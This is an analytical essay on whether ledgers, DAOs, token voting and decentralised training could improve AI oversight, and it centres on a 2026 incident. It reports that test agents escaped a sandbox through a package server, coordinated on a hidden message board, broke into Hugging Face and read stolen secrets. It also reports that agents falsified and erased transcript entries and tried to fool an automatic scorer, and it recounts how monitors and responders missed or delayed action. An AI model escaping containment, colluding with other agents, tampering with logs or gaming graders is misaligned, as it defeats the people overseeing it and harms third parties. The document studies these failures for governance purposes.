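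Neither company blamed the cryptography. TradeLens had a completeness problem because nobody could force ports and carriers to contribute, and the record of a container's journey had gaps wherever one did not. Browsers solved the same problem for website certificates by rejecting unlogged ones, but no customs service refused containers that were missing from TradeLens. Competitors may well decline to contribute to a safety ledger founded by two leading AI companies, too. Even full participation would not have solved the oracle problem, since the ledger stored what an exporter said was in the container.

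### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best, and ran them in an environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems using flaws in those systems and credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the company's machines and downloaded four private collections of its code. In a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test.

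*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of METR's outside team. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised on the package server. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they mostly aimed to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

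| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could read the records | When somebody looked | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training leave notes for one another on the package server, and some reach the internet | OpenAI | A team at OpenAI saw some of it around 26 May | August |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents scanning the internal network | OpenAI | OpenAI's responders investigated and let the test continue | August |
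| 4–5 July | The package server fails after heavy use by agents | OpenAI | Responders found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of it | The server's maker heard about the flaw on 6 July, the public about the takeover in August |
| 8–10 July | Agents start a new message board and reach the internet again | OpenAI | After the alert of 19 July | 21 July, in outline |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Each company could read its own | Hugging Face that week, OpenAI on 20 July | The attack on 16 July, OpenAI's part in it on 21 July |
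| 19 July | Agents take over more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | The same day | August |

### What a ledger would have changed

The records mostly existed, but people failed to act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's report. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders traced the scanning to the test and noticed that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. When the server failed a week later, responders rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the message board was.

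A ledger would have made no difference to those decisions. Witnesses do not read the entries, so they would have certified the alert of 27 June without objecting. An outsider with a right to see serious alerts might have objected to continuing the test, but OpenAI could email the alerts to such a person without a ledger.

OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents after noticing them. On 19 July its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began shutting down the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of the company's stores.

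Hugging Face did better with its own records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion by using a language model to separate real warnings from routine ones. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models rejected the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so staff ran an open-weight model on their own computers. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that reconstructing the events by hand was impractical. Publishing such a log would not make it understandable to an ordinary citizen.

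On 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI says it got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its data, though Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to the 16th. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server and an outside storage account that the agents used, and both companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

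Comparing the two companies' records revealed the link, and neither company could have altered the other's record. A shared list of hashed stolen credentials might have exposed it sooner, because the same credential always gives the same hash. But OpenAI would first have had to look at its agents' files, which it did only on 20 July.

Agents worked out how to falsify transcripts by making them show a command the agents had not run, or a result the command had not produced. Wijk and colleagues found such entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), although all of them were small and obvious experiments. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless METR received a different set of records.

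A hash chain would have preserved these false entries along with the true ones, because the agents falsified them before the system recorded them. Recording each agent's commands from outside the machine it could tamper with would have been more useful. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people.

Agents also tried to erase parts of their transcripts, which hashing can protect against. Wijk and colleagues found no successful erasure up to 13 July. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the underlying system to edit it, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out material changes to the board, though they thought them unlikely. This is where a tamper-evident log could have brought the clearest benefit. If OpenAI had sent a Merkle root of the server's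 files to an outside witness every hour, the investigators could have checked the copy against the roots.

A ledger could not have restored records the system never saved. Wijk and colleagues estimate that environment resets erased the records of 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. Some transcripts also seem to stop early, and a few agents exchanged files through outside services.

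OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public about its role within about a day of making the connection, but it kept the warnings of May, June and early July to itself until August. If it had recorded commitments to its incident files on a ledger, outsiders could later have checked the dates, but they would have learned nothing at the time. A ledger could also have preserved each version of the public statements that both companies later edited. Dubach reasonably says in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the edits themselves were not a failure, but that silently changing the claims would be. A dated correction on an ordinary web page is usually enough to avoid that.

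### What METR could see

OpenAI let three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They started with about 80 transcripts. OpenAI then added about 200 more, and late on the last day of the first visit it handed over the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

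The investigators checked for missing transcripts by picking messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. On 3 August the investigators had offered an optional plan for getting much broader data. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying that collecting the rest would take much longer. In mid-August, however, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

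With this larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action and another six to an agent. Only one remained. If the agents behind 5% of messages had been missing from the transcripts, the chance of failing to trace at most one message out of 100 would have been

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 3.7%

So the set was probably close to complete for agents that used this board. The investigators established this without a ledger, by comparing two records of the same events. But both records came from OpenAI, and the investigators relied on its assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts. If OpenAI had committed to every transcript in July, they could have checked this themselves. A committed list of all the tens of thousands of runs would also have let them draw their own sample instead of relying on OpenAI to search for relevant ones.

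The investigators also faced limits unrelated to the quality of the records. They could not question the internal research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, and they received exact times for only 20 actions. The agreed scope excluded the earlier episodes in training, the takeover of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, the safeguards, and the company's handling of the incident. The investigators therefore could not assess the 27 June decision to let the test continue, although it fell within the dates they were studying.

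OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, and it limited them to thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions but admit that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. No ledger would remove that worry, because they needed the company's permission to investigate at all.

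Wijk and colleagues also depended on the developer's model. They had time to read only a small part of the transcripts, so they used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied. It would have been sensible to check its analysis with a model from another developer.

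The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. METR wants outside experts to have more access in future, so that they can run the models involved and analyse their training data. Evaluators embedded in a company might find this access easier to arrange than visiting evaluators would.

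### The Medicare portal

The people affected by another incident took much longer to learn of it. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

So nobody at OpenAI knew about the access for at least a month. Either its systems had not recorded the access or nobody had recognised it in the records. A ledger would not have supplied a missing entry or made anyone recognise an existing one. The portal probably kept its own logs, as Hugging Face's systems did, and the government did not need OpenAI's permission to read them.

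OpenAI told the government about the access 10 to 40 days after learning of it, depending on when in August it found out. If OpenAI had committed to its first internal report on the day it was written, an investigator could later establish the exact delay. That would be useful evidence if the law set a deadline for reporting incidents. But Medicare would not have learned of the access from the commitment in August.

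### Authorisation before each action

Supporters of standards such as Proof-of-Control can reply that a log is the wrong thing to test, because they also want agents to prove that they have permission before they act. Blocking an agent that lacked this proof might have stopped the attack.

OpenAI's report gives this some support. Its coding product has a review mode in which a second model examines actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out, and can block risky ones or ask the user to confirm them. OpenAI later ran the reviewer on transcripts from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. These results are preliminary, and METR's team did not check them. They suggest that OpenAI already had a tool that could have stopped much of the attack but had not used it in the test.

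People could not have approved every action. If each of the 1,200 agents took 1,000 actions and a person needed ten seconds to approve each one, approving them all would take more than 3,300 hours. Software would have had to make most of the decisions, according to rules or its own judgement.

A program that checked only whether a credential was valid would also have allowed some of the early steps. The agents could build their message board with only the permission they needed to install packages. Later they used other people's valid credentials and obtained administrator rights that the package server accepted as genuine. Requiring a person's signature on the exact action, as in the clinic payment example, would have made stolen credentials far less useful. But it would not have helped where a software flaw made Hugging Face's systems run the agents' commands without checking for permission.

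The number of agents matters too. Suppose a reviewer blocks 90% of dangerous actions and a break-in takes three of them in a row. A single agent gets through with a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. If 700 agents each try once, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

In reality, a reviewer might block the same trick every time, which would lower the figure, but the agents also shared whatever worked, which would raise it. If the agents try one after another and the first refusal ends the whole test, the probability falls back to about 0.1%. A reviewer that can only block individual attempts is therefore much weaker than one that can stop every agent or alert someone who will.

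OpenAI says it now intends to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The staff on call on 27 June knew their alert was real, so under a rule like this they should have stopped the test.

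## Whether token voting and distributed training disperse control

A few OpenAI employees decided on 27 June to let the test continue. Some blockchain developers want to take such decisions away from companies. Under their proposals, many people would train a model together on their own computers and vote on what it may do. A blockchain would count the votes and pay the participants. Several groups have already trained models over the internet, but they have shared the computing much more widely than the decisions.

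### From a vote to its execution

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a body whose members make decisions by voting, usually with votes weighted by how many of its tokens they hold. One example is Compound, a lending service on Ethereum. In 2024, anyone who controlled 25,000 of its 10 million tokens could propose a change, such as moving money from the treasury to a particular account. The proposal contained the exact instructions for Compound's smart contracts. Members voted for three days, and the proposal passed if it had more votes for than against and at least 400,000 in favour. After two more days, during which unhappy users could withdraw their money, anyone could trigger the instructions without the cooperation of a bank or employee.

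Other DAOs rely more on human decisions. Allen and colleagues note that a few trusted signers often control the treasury, and that many DAOs have a security council that can overturn a vote if it suspects fraud.

If the members of a DAO vote that an AI model must stop helping users break into computer systems, a smart contract can record the decision, but it cannot change weights stored outside the blockchain. Someone must retrain the model, and everyone who runs it must switch to the new version. Smart contracts cannot yet enforce this by confiscating deposits, because proofs of training remain impractical for large models.

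A DAO that pays for the computing could enforce its votes in a cruder way, with a smart contract that pays the developer monthly and stops when an evaluator reports that the developer has ignored a vote. This works only if the evaluator is honest and the developer still needs the money.

Members also could not sensibly vote on everything. Allen and colleagues think community votes are better suited to questions of value, such as which principles a model should follow, than to technical choices, such as how many layers it should have. Safety tests involve both, because setting the score at which a release becomes unacceptable takes expertise and a judgement about risk.

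Public votes on a model's principles don't need a blockchain. Allen and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment involving Anthropic in which members of the public suggested principles for a model and voted on them. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard set, but Anthropic remained free to ignore the vote.

### Who holds the votes

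Under one token, one vote, a person with 1,000 tokens outvotes 999 people with one token each. Shareholders vote in much the same way. The case for this is reasonable when the decision is about an investment, because the largest holders have the most to lose. It is weaker when the decision is about a dangerous AI model, which could harm people who own no tokens.

Researchers have found that a few members hold most of the votes in DAOs. In 2022 the analysis firm Chainalysis looked at ten large DAOs and reported that in several, fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. A 2023 study by Johnnatan Messias and colleagues found that ten voters held 58% of the voting power in Compound and 45% in Uniswap, a currency exchange on Ethereum. On average, fewer than three voters supplied half the votes a Compound proposal received.

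Low turnout gives large holders still more influence. In July 2024 a group of Compound investors proposed moving 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, into a fund the group had designed. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Only 13% of all tokens were used to vote, so holders of less than 7% decided the result. Other members called it an attack, and the group gave up the plan days later in return for a different scheme to pay token holders.

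People can vote with borrowed tokens. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency and deposited it in Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. The deposit gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes, enough under an emergency rule to carry out a proposal at once. The proposal sent Beanstalk's funds to the attacker, who repaid the loan within the same transaction and kept more than $75 million. Compound would have blocked this attack because it counts the tokens people held before voting began, but that rule doesn't stop someone from borrowing tokens for a week.

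Companies that hold other people's tokens can vote with them. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Steem, where a takeover occurred in 2020, among the networks with known takeover risks. The entrepreneur Justin Sun had bought the company behind Steem, and users who distrusted him froze the company's tokens. Three cryptocurrency exchanges then used their customers' deposited tokens to vote in validators friendly to Sun. Within three weeks, many users had moved to Hive, a copy of the ledger that left out Sun's tokens. They could do this because anyone could copy the whole system, whereas members of a DAO that governs an AI model could do so only if they had the model's weights.

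One person, one vote would remove the advantage of wealth, but a blockchain records accounts, and one person can open thousands of them. Creating fake identities in this way is known as a Sybil attack. It also undermines quadratic voting, a compromise in which a member's votes equal the square root of the member's tokens. A member with 10,000 tokens then gets 100 votes, while 100 members with 100 tokens each get 10 votes each, or 1,000 together. But if the rich member spreads *T* tokens over *k* accounts, the total is

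k × √(T/k) = √(kT)

With 100 accounts, she also has 1,000 votes. Preventing this requires proof that each account belongs to a different person. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's eyes to provide that proof. Allen and colleagues point out that identity checks conflict with the privacy that blockchain users expect, and existing checks are imperfect. Whoever runs the checks would also control who can vote, and a verified person could still sell a vote.

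### Bittensor

Bittensor is the main test of whether a blockchain can organise AI development. It pays people in its own currency, TAO, for work such as generating text or training models. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets, or markets for particular tasks, in March 2026, when all TAO was worth about $3.4 billion. Each subnet has up to 256 participants. Miners do the work, and validators score it. The network regularly creates new currency, of which 41% goes to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner.

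Bittensor weights each validator's scores by its stake, the tokens that it or its backers have locked up. Suppose three validators with stakes of 60, 20 and 20 give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The ordinary median is 0.8, but the stake-weighted median that Bittensor uses is 0.2, because the first validator has more than half the stake. Bittensor's software then lowers the other two scores to 0.2. This protects miners and validators from a dishonest minority, but not from anyone who holds a majority of the stake. Validators also earn less when their scores differ from the weighted median, so they have a reason to agree with the largest holder even when that holder is wrong.

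*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed daily records of 121,567 accounts in all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts could have formed a majority.

Miners' rewards also appeared to depend more on their stake than on the quality of their work. Rewards typically had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with validators' trust in the miners' work.

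The 90% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because miners outnumber validators and many have little stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held about 66% in the median subnet. Accounts also don't correspond exactly to people, because one investor may own many accounts and one validator may hold stake for many small investors. Bittensor changed how it values subnets the day after the study period ended, so the numbers may be different now. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which runs a decentralised AI platform, though they used public records that anyone can check.

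One paper proposes limiting how much stake counts toward any one account's vote. In its tests, a cap at the 88th percentile increased the number of accounts needed for a majority. But a large holder could avoid the cap by opening more accounts, which is also a weakness of quadratic voting.

### Who can change Bittensor

Stake determines how Bittensor distributes rewards, and Allen and colleagues write that the network uses token-weighted voting to govern its subnets. But for changes to the network itself, *Governance*, part of Bittensor's documentation, states, "There is no on-chain voting today." A group called the Triumvirate can upgrade the software and change its rules, using three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network.

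Bittensor's users once had more of a check on the foundation. An earlier edition of Bittensor's *Governance*, from December 2024, describes a Senate of the leading validators. More than half of the Senate had to approve proposals from the Triumvirate, whose members were foundation employees. Developers have since removed the Senate from the software.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, describes a replacement that was still in development. A group of up to 20 selected people would make proposals, which two of the Triumvirate's three members would have to approve. Each approved proposal would then go to at most 32 reviewers, half chosen for their stake and half for owning the subnets with the highest token prices. It would take effect unless 51% of the reviewers, or 17 of the full 32, voted against it within a period of at most two days. DAO members seldom vote, so treating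 silence as approval favours the Triumvirate.

Central control has helped Bittensor in an emergency. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* reports that a thief began emptying users' accounts at 7:06 p.m. on 2 July 2024, after distributing a malicious software package. The foundation noticed unusual transfers 20 minutes later. At 7:41 it cut the validators off from the network, which stopped all transactions. If thousands of independent operators had needed to agree first, the thief would probably have taken more. But the foundation could use the same power to stop anyone else's transactions.

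A dispute over this power became public in April 2026. Covenant AI had recently used Bittensor to train a 72-billion-parameter model, which supporters cited as the best evidence that decentralised development works. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced the company was leaving Bittensor, saying that its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, taking away the company's power to moderate its discussion channels, shutting down its infrastructure, and selling tokens to pressure it. The price of TAO fell 15% within two hours.

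The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied most of this the next day. He said he had no power to suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets, as any holder could. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves called honest criticism. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's accusations.

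The dispute reveals two problems, whoever was right. Bittensor's own documentation confirms that three keys control the network, though not that Steeves controls them. His defence also shows how a rich token holder can hurt a project without any special privilege. Since February 2025, buying and selling a subnet's tokens has affected how much new currency the subnet receives. A large investor who sells can therefore cut a team's income, whether to punish the team or because the investment looks bad.

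Bittensor responded by changing the rules on who owns a subnet. TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping* reports that the network now has a system for locking tokens. Steeves had said that with such locks, investors would get a warning before a subnet's owner left and could back another team. The locks may protect investors from another sudden departure, but they don't affect the three keys.

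### Training a model over the internet

Covenant's training run was still a technical achievement. Developers normally train large models in a single data centre because the chips have to exchange results after every step, often more than once a second. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one exchange over a home internet connection would take tens of minutes for a model with billions of parameters.

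Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how the participants, or peers, avoided most of this traffic. Each peer had a full copy of the model and trained it alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes. It then worked out how far its copy had moved from the shared version and sent the others a compressed summary. The software divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and kept only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these needed 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. At the usual 32 bits per number, the saving is

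(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Because the peers also communicated only once every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged everything at every step. Each peer saved the changes it had left out and added 95% of them to its next summary, so small changes that were repeatedly in the same direction added up and were eventually sent.

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round over connections with a download speed of 500 megabits per second, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time on training. But each peer's summary is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at that speed would take about ten minutes. The reported time fits a connection eight times as fast, so they may have written megabits where they meant megabytes. If so, the method needs better connections than most homes have.

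The finished Covenant model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but did slightly worse on several tests of common sense. Meta released its model in 2023 and trained it on almost twice as much text. Training over the internet can therefore produce a respectable model, though one about three years behind those of the leading companies.

Anyone could join the run without permission, but a peer was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and a server with that many costs several hundred thousand dollars. At least 70 peers took part over the whole run. No more than 20 could contribute to any one round, and an average of 16.9 did.

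The peers supplied computing power but did not decide what to build. Covenant's team chose the model's design and training text, and adjusted the training settings partway through when fewer peers joined than expected. A validator scored the peers' summaries and selected which ones to use. It gave a negative score to any peer whose summary improved the model more on random text than on the peer's assigned text, since this suggested copying. This is a sensible defence against cheating, but it gives whoever runs the validator control over every change to the model. All the summaries also passed through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare, which could have interrupted the run by closing the accounts.

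Pluralis Research, the company behind *Agora*, came closer to training on ordinary people's computers. Its system divides a model into seven stages and gives each machine only one. Each machine compresses its results about a hundredfold and passes them to a machine with the next stage. The network keeps running when machines leave. During the 40-day run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For a given amount of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a conventional data centre with H100 chips.

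The compute estimates in the table use a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text.

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Estimated compute | 4.8 × 10²³ operations | 2.6 × 10²² operations |
| Participants | At least 70 peers, up to 20 per round | 330 contributed machines |
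| Typical hardware | Eight data-centre chips per peer | Consumer graphics cards |
| What each participant holds | The whole model | One of seven stages |
| Who controls participation | A validator selects contributions | A single program, the Authorizer, admits machines |

Pluralis also kept some central control. The Authorizer checks that each machine runs the approved software and assigns the machine a stage. Pluralis hosts the services that monitor the run and save copies of the model. Avraham and colleagues say no single party ever has the full weights, but if those saved copies cover all seven stages, Pluralis could assemble the full model.

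Keeping the weights from participants is part of the business plan. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) argues that contributors can earn money from a shared model only if people have to use the network to get access to it. A participant could try to collect all the stages by joining again and again under different names. If the network assigned seven stages at random, this would take on average

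7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7) ≈ 18 attempts

The proposed defence is to keep changing how the stages fit together. In a simplified version, one stage doubles its output on Monday and the next stage halves its input, so the model's answers stay the same. On Tuesday the stages use a factor of three instead of two, so a stage stolen on Monday no longer fits one stolen on Tuesday.

This would make theft harder, an advantage over an ordinary open-weight model. But participants could not do what Steem's users did. If the people running the network made a bad decision, contributors could withdraw their computers but not take the model with them. An independent evaluator would also have to test the model through the network, with no more access than a customer.

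### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. The compute in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap after *t* years would be

1,000 × (5/20)ᵗ

and would close in about five years. That is a long time to extend a trend that began with tiny experiments. It is much easier to go from one server to 20 than from 20 to 20,000.

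Covenant's method would also need changes to work at that size. Using 1,000 times as much compute in the same time would take about 17,000 peers. If each peer downloaded a 2-gigabyte summary from every other peer, it would receive 34 terabytes per round. Even at the faster of the two connection speeds, this would take about 19 hours for every 20 minutes of training, and a bigger model would produce bigger summaries. Averaging the summaries within small groups first would greatly reduce the traffic, but somebody would have to run the groups.

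Decentralised training could weaken the largest AI companies' control without catching up with them. A university or a small country could join with others to train a model for its own language, and nobody could withdraw it the way the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. But participants would still mostly buy their chips from Nvidia, and large companies can use the same methods to connect their own data centres. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, an influential early method in which computers train separately for many steps before sharing updates. If these methods help companies with millions of chips as much as they help volunteers, the gap between them may not close.

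Distributed training could also make AI harder to regulate. Plan A and similar proposals rely on inspectors finding large data centres, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. Covenant's training run used an average of roughly 135 chips in about 17 groups, and an eight-chip server draws about as much power as a few homes. A government that wanted to break an agreement could spread a much larger run over many small sites.

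Laws that set a compute threshold don't depend on where the chips are. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and gives its provider extra duties. Covenant's run used about a twentieth of that amount. If decentralised runs keep growing 20-fold a year, one could cross that threshold about a year after Covenant's, and regulators would then have to decide who the provider was.

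Open projects are fairly easy to find, since they have to advertise for participants and often publish their activity on a blockchain. Regulators could also pressure the companies these projects depend on, such as Cloudflare. A secret training run among a few trusted partners would be a bigger problem, because it would need neither advertisements nor a public ledger. Tracking individual chips, as Shavit proposed, would help more than searching for large buildings, but inspectors would have to visit many more places.

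### Who answers for harm

Suppose hundreds of strangers train a model together, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital may want compensation, but no company made the model. American courts have not decided such a case, but they have dealt with two financial services whose founders said nobody was in charge.

bZeroX ran a service for trading with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders transferred control to a group of token holders, later called Ooki DAO. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates such trading, the founders believed this would put the service beyond the reach of regulators. The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022. The agency had no address for the DAO, so it delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted them in the DAO's online forum. A federal judge in California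 accepted this method of delivery and ruled that the agency could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, roughly a group of people who act together without forming a company. In June 2023 he imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to close.

The DAO never appeared in court, so the judge heard its side only from industry groups that had asked to take part. The case still showed that handing control to token holders does not automatically exempt a service from the law. The CFTC treated everyone who had voted with their tokens as a member of the association. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger objected that this would discourage voting. Her objection is a good one because a careful member who votes against a dangerous proposal could face more legal risk than one who never votes, and DAOs already have too few voters.

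In November 2024, another California judge ruled at an early stage of a private lawsuit against Lido DAO that large investors could be liable as partners because they had allegedly helped to run the organisation. This is probably a better rule for AI, because it applies to the people with real influence.

In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. Some of the service's smart contracts were immutable, meaning nobody could change them or switch them off. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction these contracts under the law it had used. That law covers property, and the court found that the contracts were not property because nobody could own them or keep others from using them.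 The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Prosecutors had more success against one of the developers, Roman Storm. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two more serious charges. Storm contested the conviction. Allen and colleagues explain that the prosecution based its argument on his work keeping the service running rather than on his having written the immutable contracts.

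The same distinction would matter for AI. A company that decides which machines may join a network or which contributions to accept, as Pluralis and Covenant did, looks much like an operator. If the developers published the model's weights and stopped work, a court could still consider whether they had been careless, but no court order would remove the copies. Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent rents computers and pays for them from its own cryptocurrency account. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator would be in that case, and existing law has no clear answer.

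One practical solution is to give the group a legal form. Since 2021, Wyoming has let a DAO register as a limited liability company, which protects ordinary members' personal assets and gives a victim a legal entity to sue. But if the DAO's treasury is empty, the victim could win the case and still receive nothing.

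## How evidence leads to consequences, with and without a ledger

A deposit avoids the problem of a DAO with an empty treasury, because the money has already been set aside when somebody breaks a rule. Some blockchain developers would have a program take the deposit automatically, or split the key to a dangerous model among several parties so that no company could release the model alone. Both ideas work for a few kinds of misconduct, but for the rest, somebody with legal power has to see the evidence, judge it and act.

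### Deposits that a program can take

Ethereum's version of slashing relies on evidence that needs no interpretation. The network's maintainers, called validators, each lock up a deposit and must not sign two different blocks for the same place in the chain. If a validator does, the two signatures prove it. Anyone can submit them, and the software then expels the validator and takes part of its deposit.

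The main penalty depends on how many validators misbehave within about 36 days. If *S* is the total deposit of those caught and *T* is the total deposit of all validators, each offender loses a share of

3S / T

up to the whole deposit. Offenders who hold 1% of all deposits lose 3%, which is mild because a small lapse is probably an accident. Offenders who hold a third could endanger the ledger, and they lose everything.

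The same method would suit a developer's safety log. If the laboratory signed two contradictory roots, a smart contract could check the signatures, take the deposit and pay part of it to whoever found them. But most of what people fear from a developer, such as a rigged test, leaves no such proof. The contract would then have to rely on an outside report, which is the oracle problem again, and the penalty would be unfair if the report was wrong.

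The deposit also has to be large. If breaking a rule is worth *G* to a company and the chance of being caught is *q*, a deposit *D* deters the company only if

D > G / q

Suppose a company can make an extra $1 billion by releasing a model three months early, and has a 50% chance of being caught. To deter it, the deposit would have to exceed $2 billion. If the company could earn 5% a year on that money elsewhere, locking it up would cost $100 million a year, so few companies would volunteer. A court that imposes a fine doesn't need the money in advance, because it can collect from anything the company owns.

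### Three approvals out of five

Split keys aim to prevent a release instead of punishing it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key that decrypts the laboratory's model is the number 42. (A real key would have about 77 digits.) The laboratory picks two random numbers, say 10 and 7, and calculates

f(x) = 42 + 10x + 7x²

keeping only the remainder after division by 101. It gives five parties the values for *x* = 1 to 5, which are 59, 90, 34, 93 and 65. Any three of them can recover the key. The first three would calculate

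3 × 59 − 3 × 90 + 34 = −59

and adding 101 gives 42. Two parties learn nothing, because every possible value of the third share leads to a different key.

Say the five are the laboratory, a regulator, an outside evaluator, an insurer and a university. The model is too dangerous to release, and each party has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If their mistakes are independent, at least three approve with a probability of

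10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

This is too optimistic, because a laboratory that asks for a release has already decided in favour of it. The protection shrinks quickly if the laboratory can also count on others' support.

| Certain to approve | Approvals still needed | Chance of a wrong release |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Three of five | 0.9% |
| The laboratory | Two of four | 5.2% |
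| The laboratory and an evaluator that depends on it | One of three | 27% |
| The laboratory, the evaluator and the insurer | None | 100% |

A case close to the one in the last row occurred in March 2022 at Ronin, a blockchain for the game Axie Infinity. Moving money out of Ronin required five of nine keys. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four, and a DAO had temporarily let it sign with a fifth and never withdrew the permission. Hackers who broke into Sky Mavis could therefore use all five, and they stole about $600 million. The transfers were on public blockchains, but nobody raised the alarm until six days later, when a user had trouble withdrawing money.

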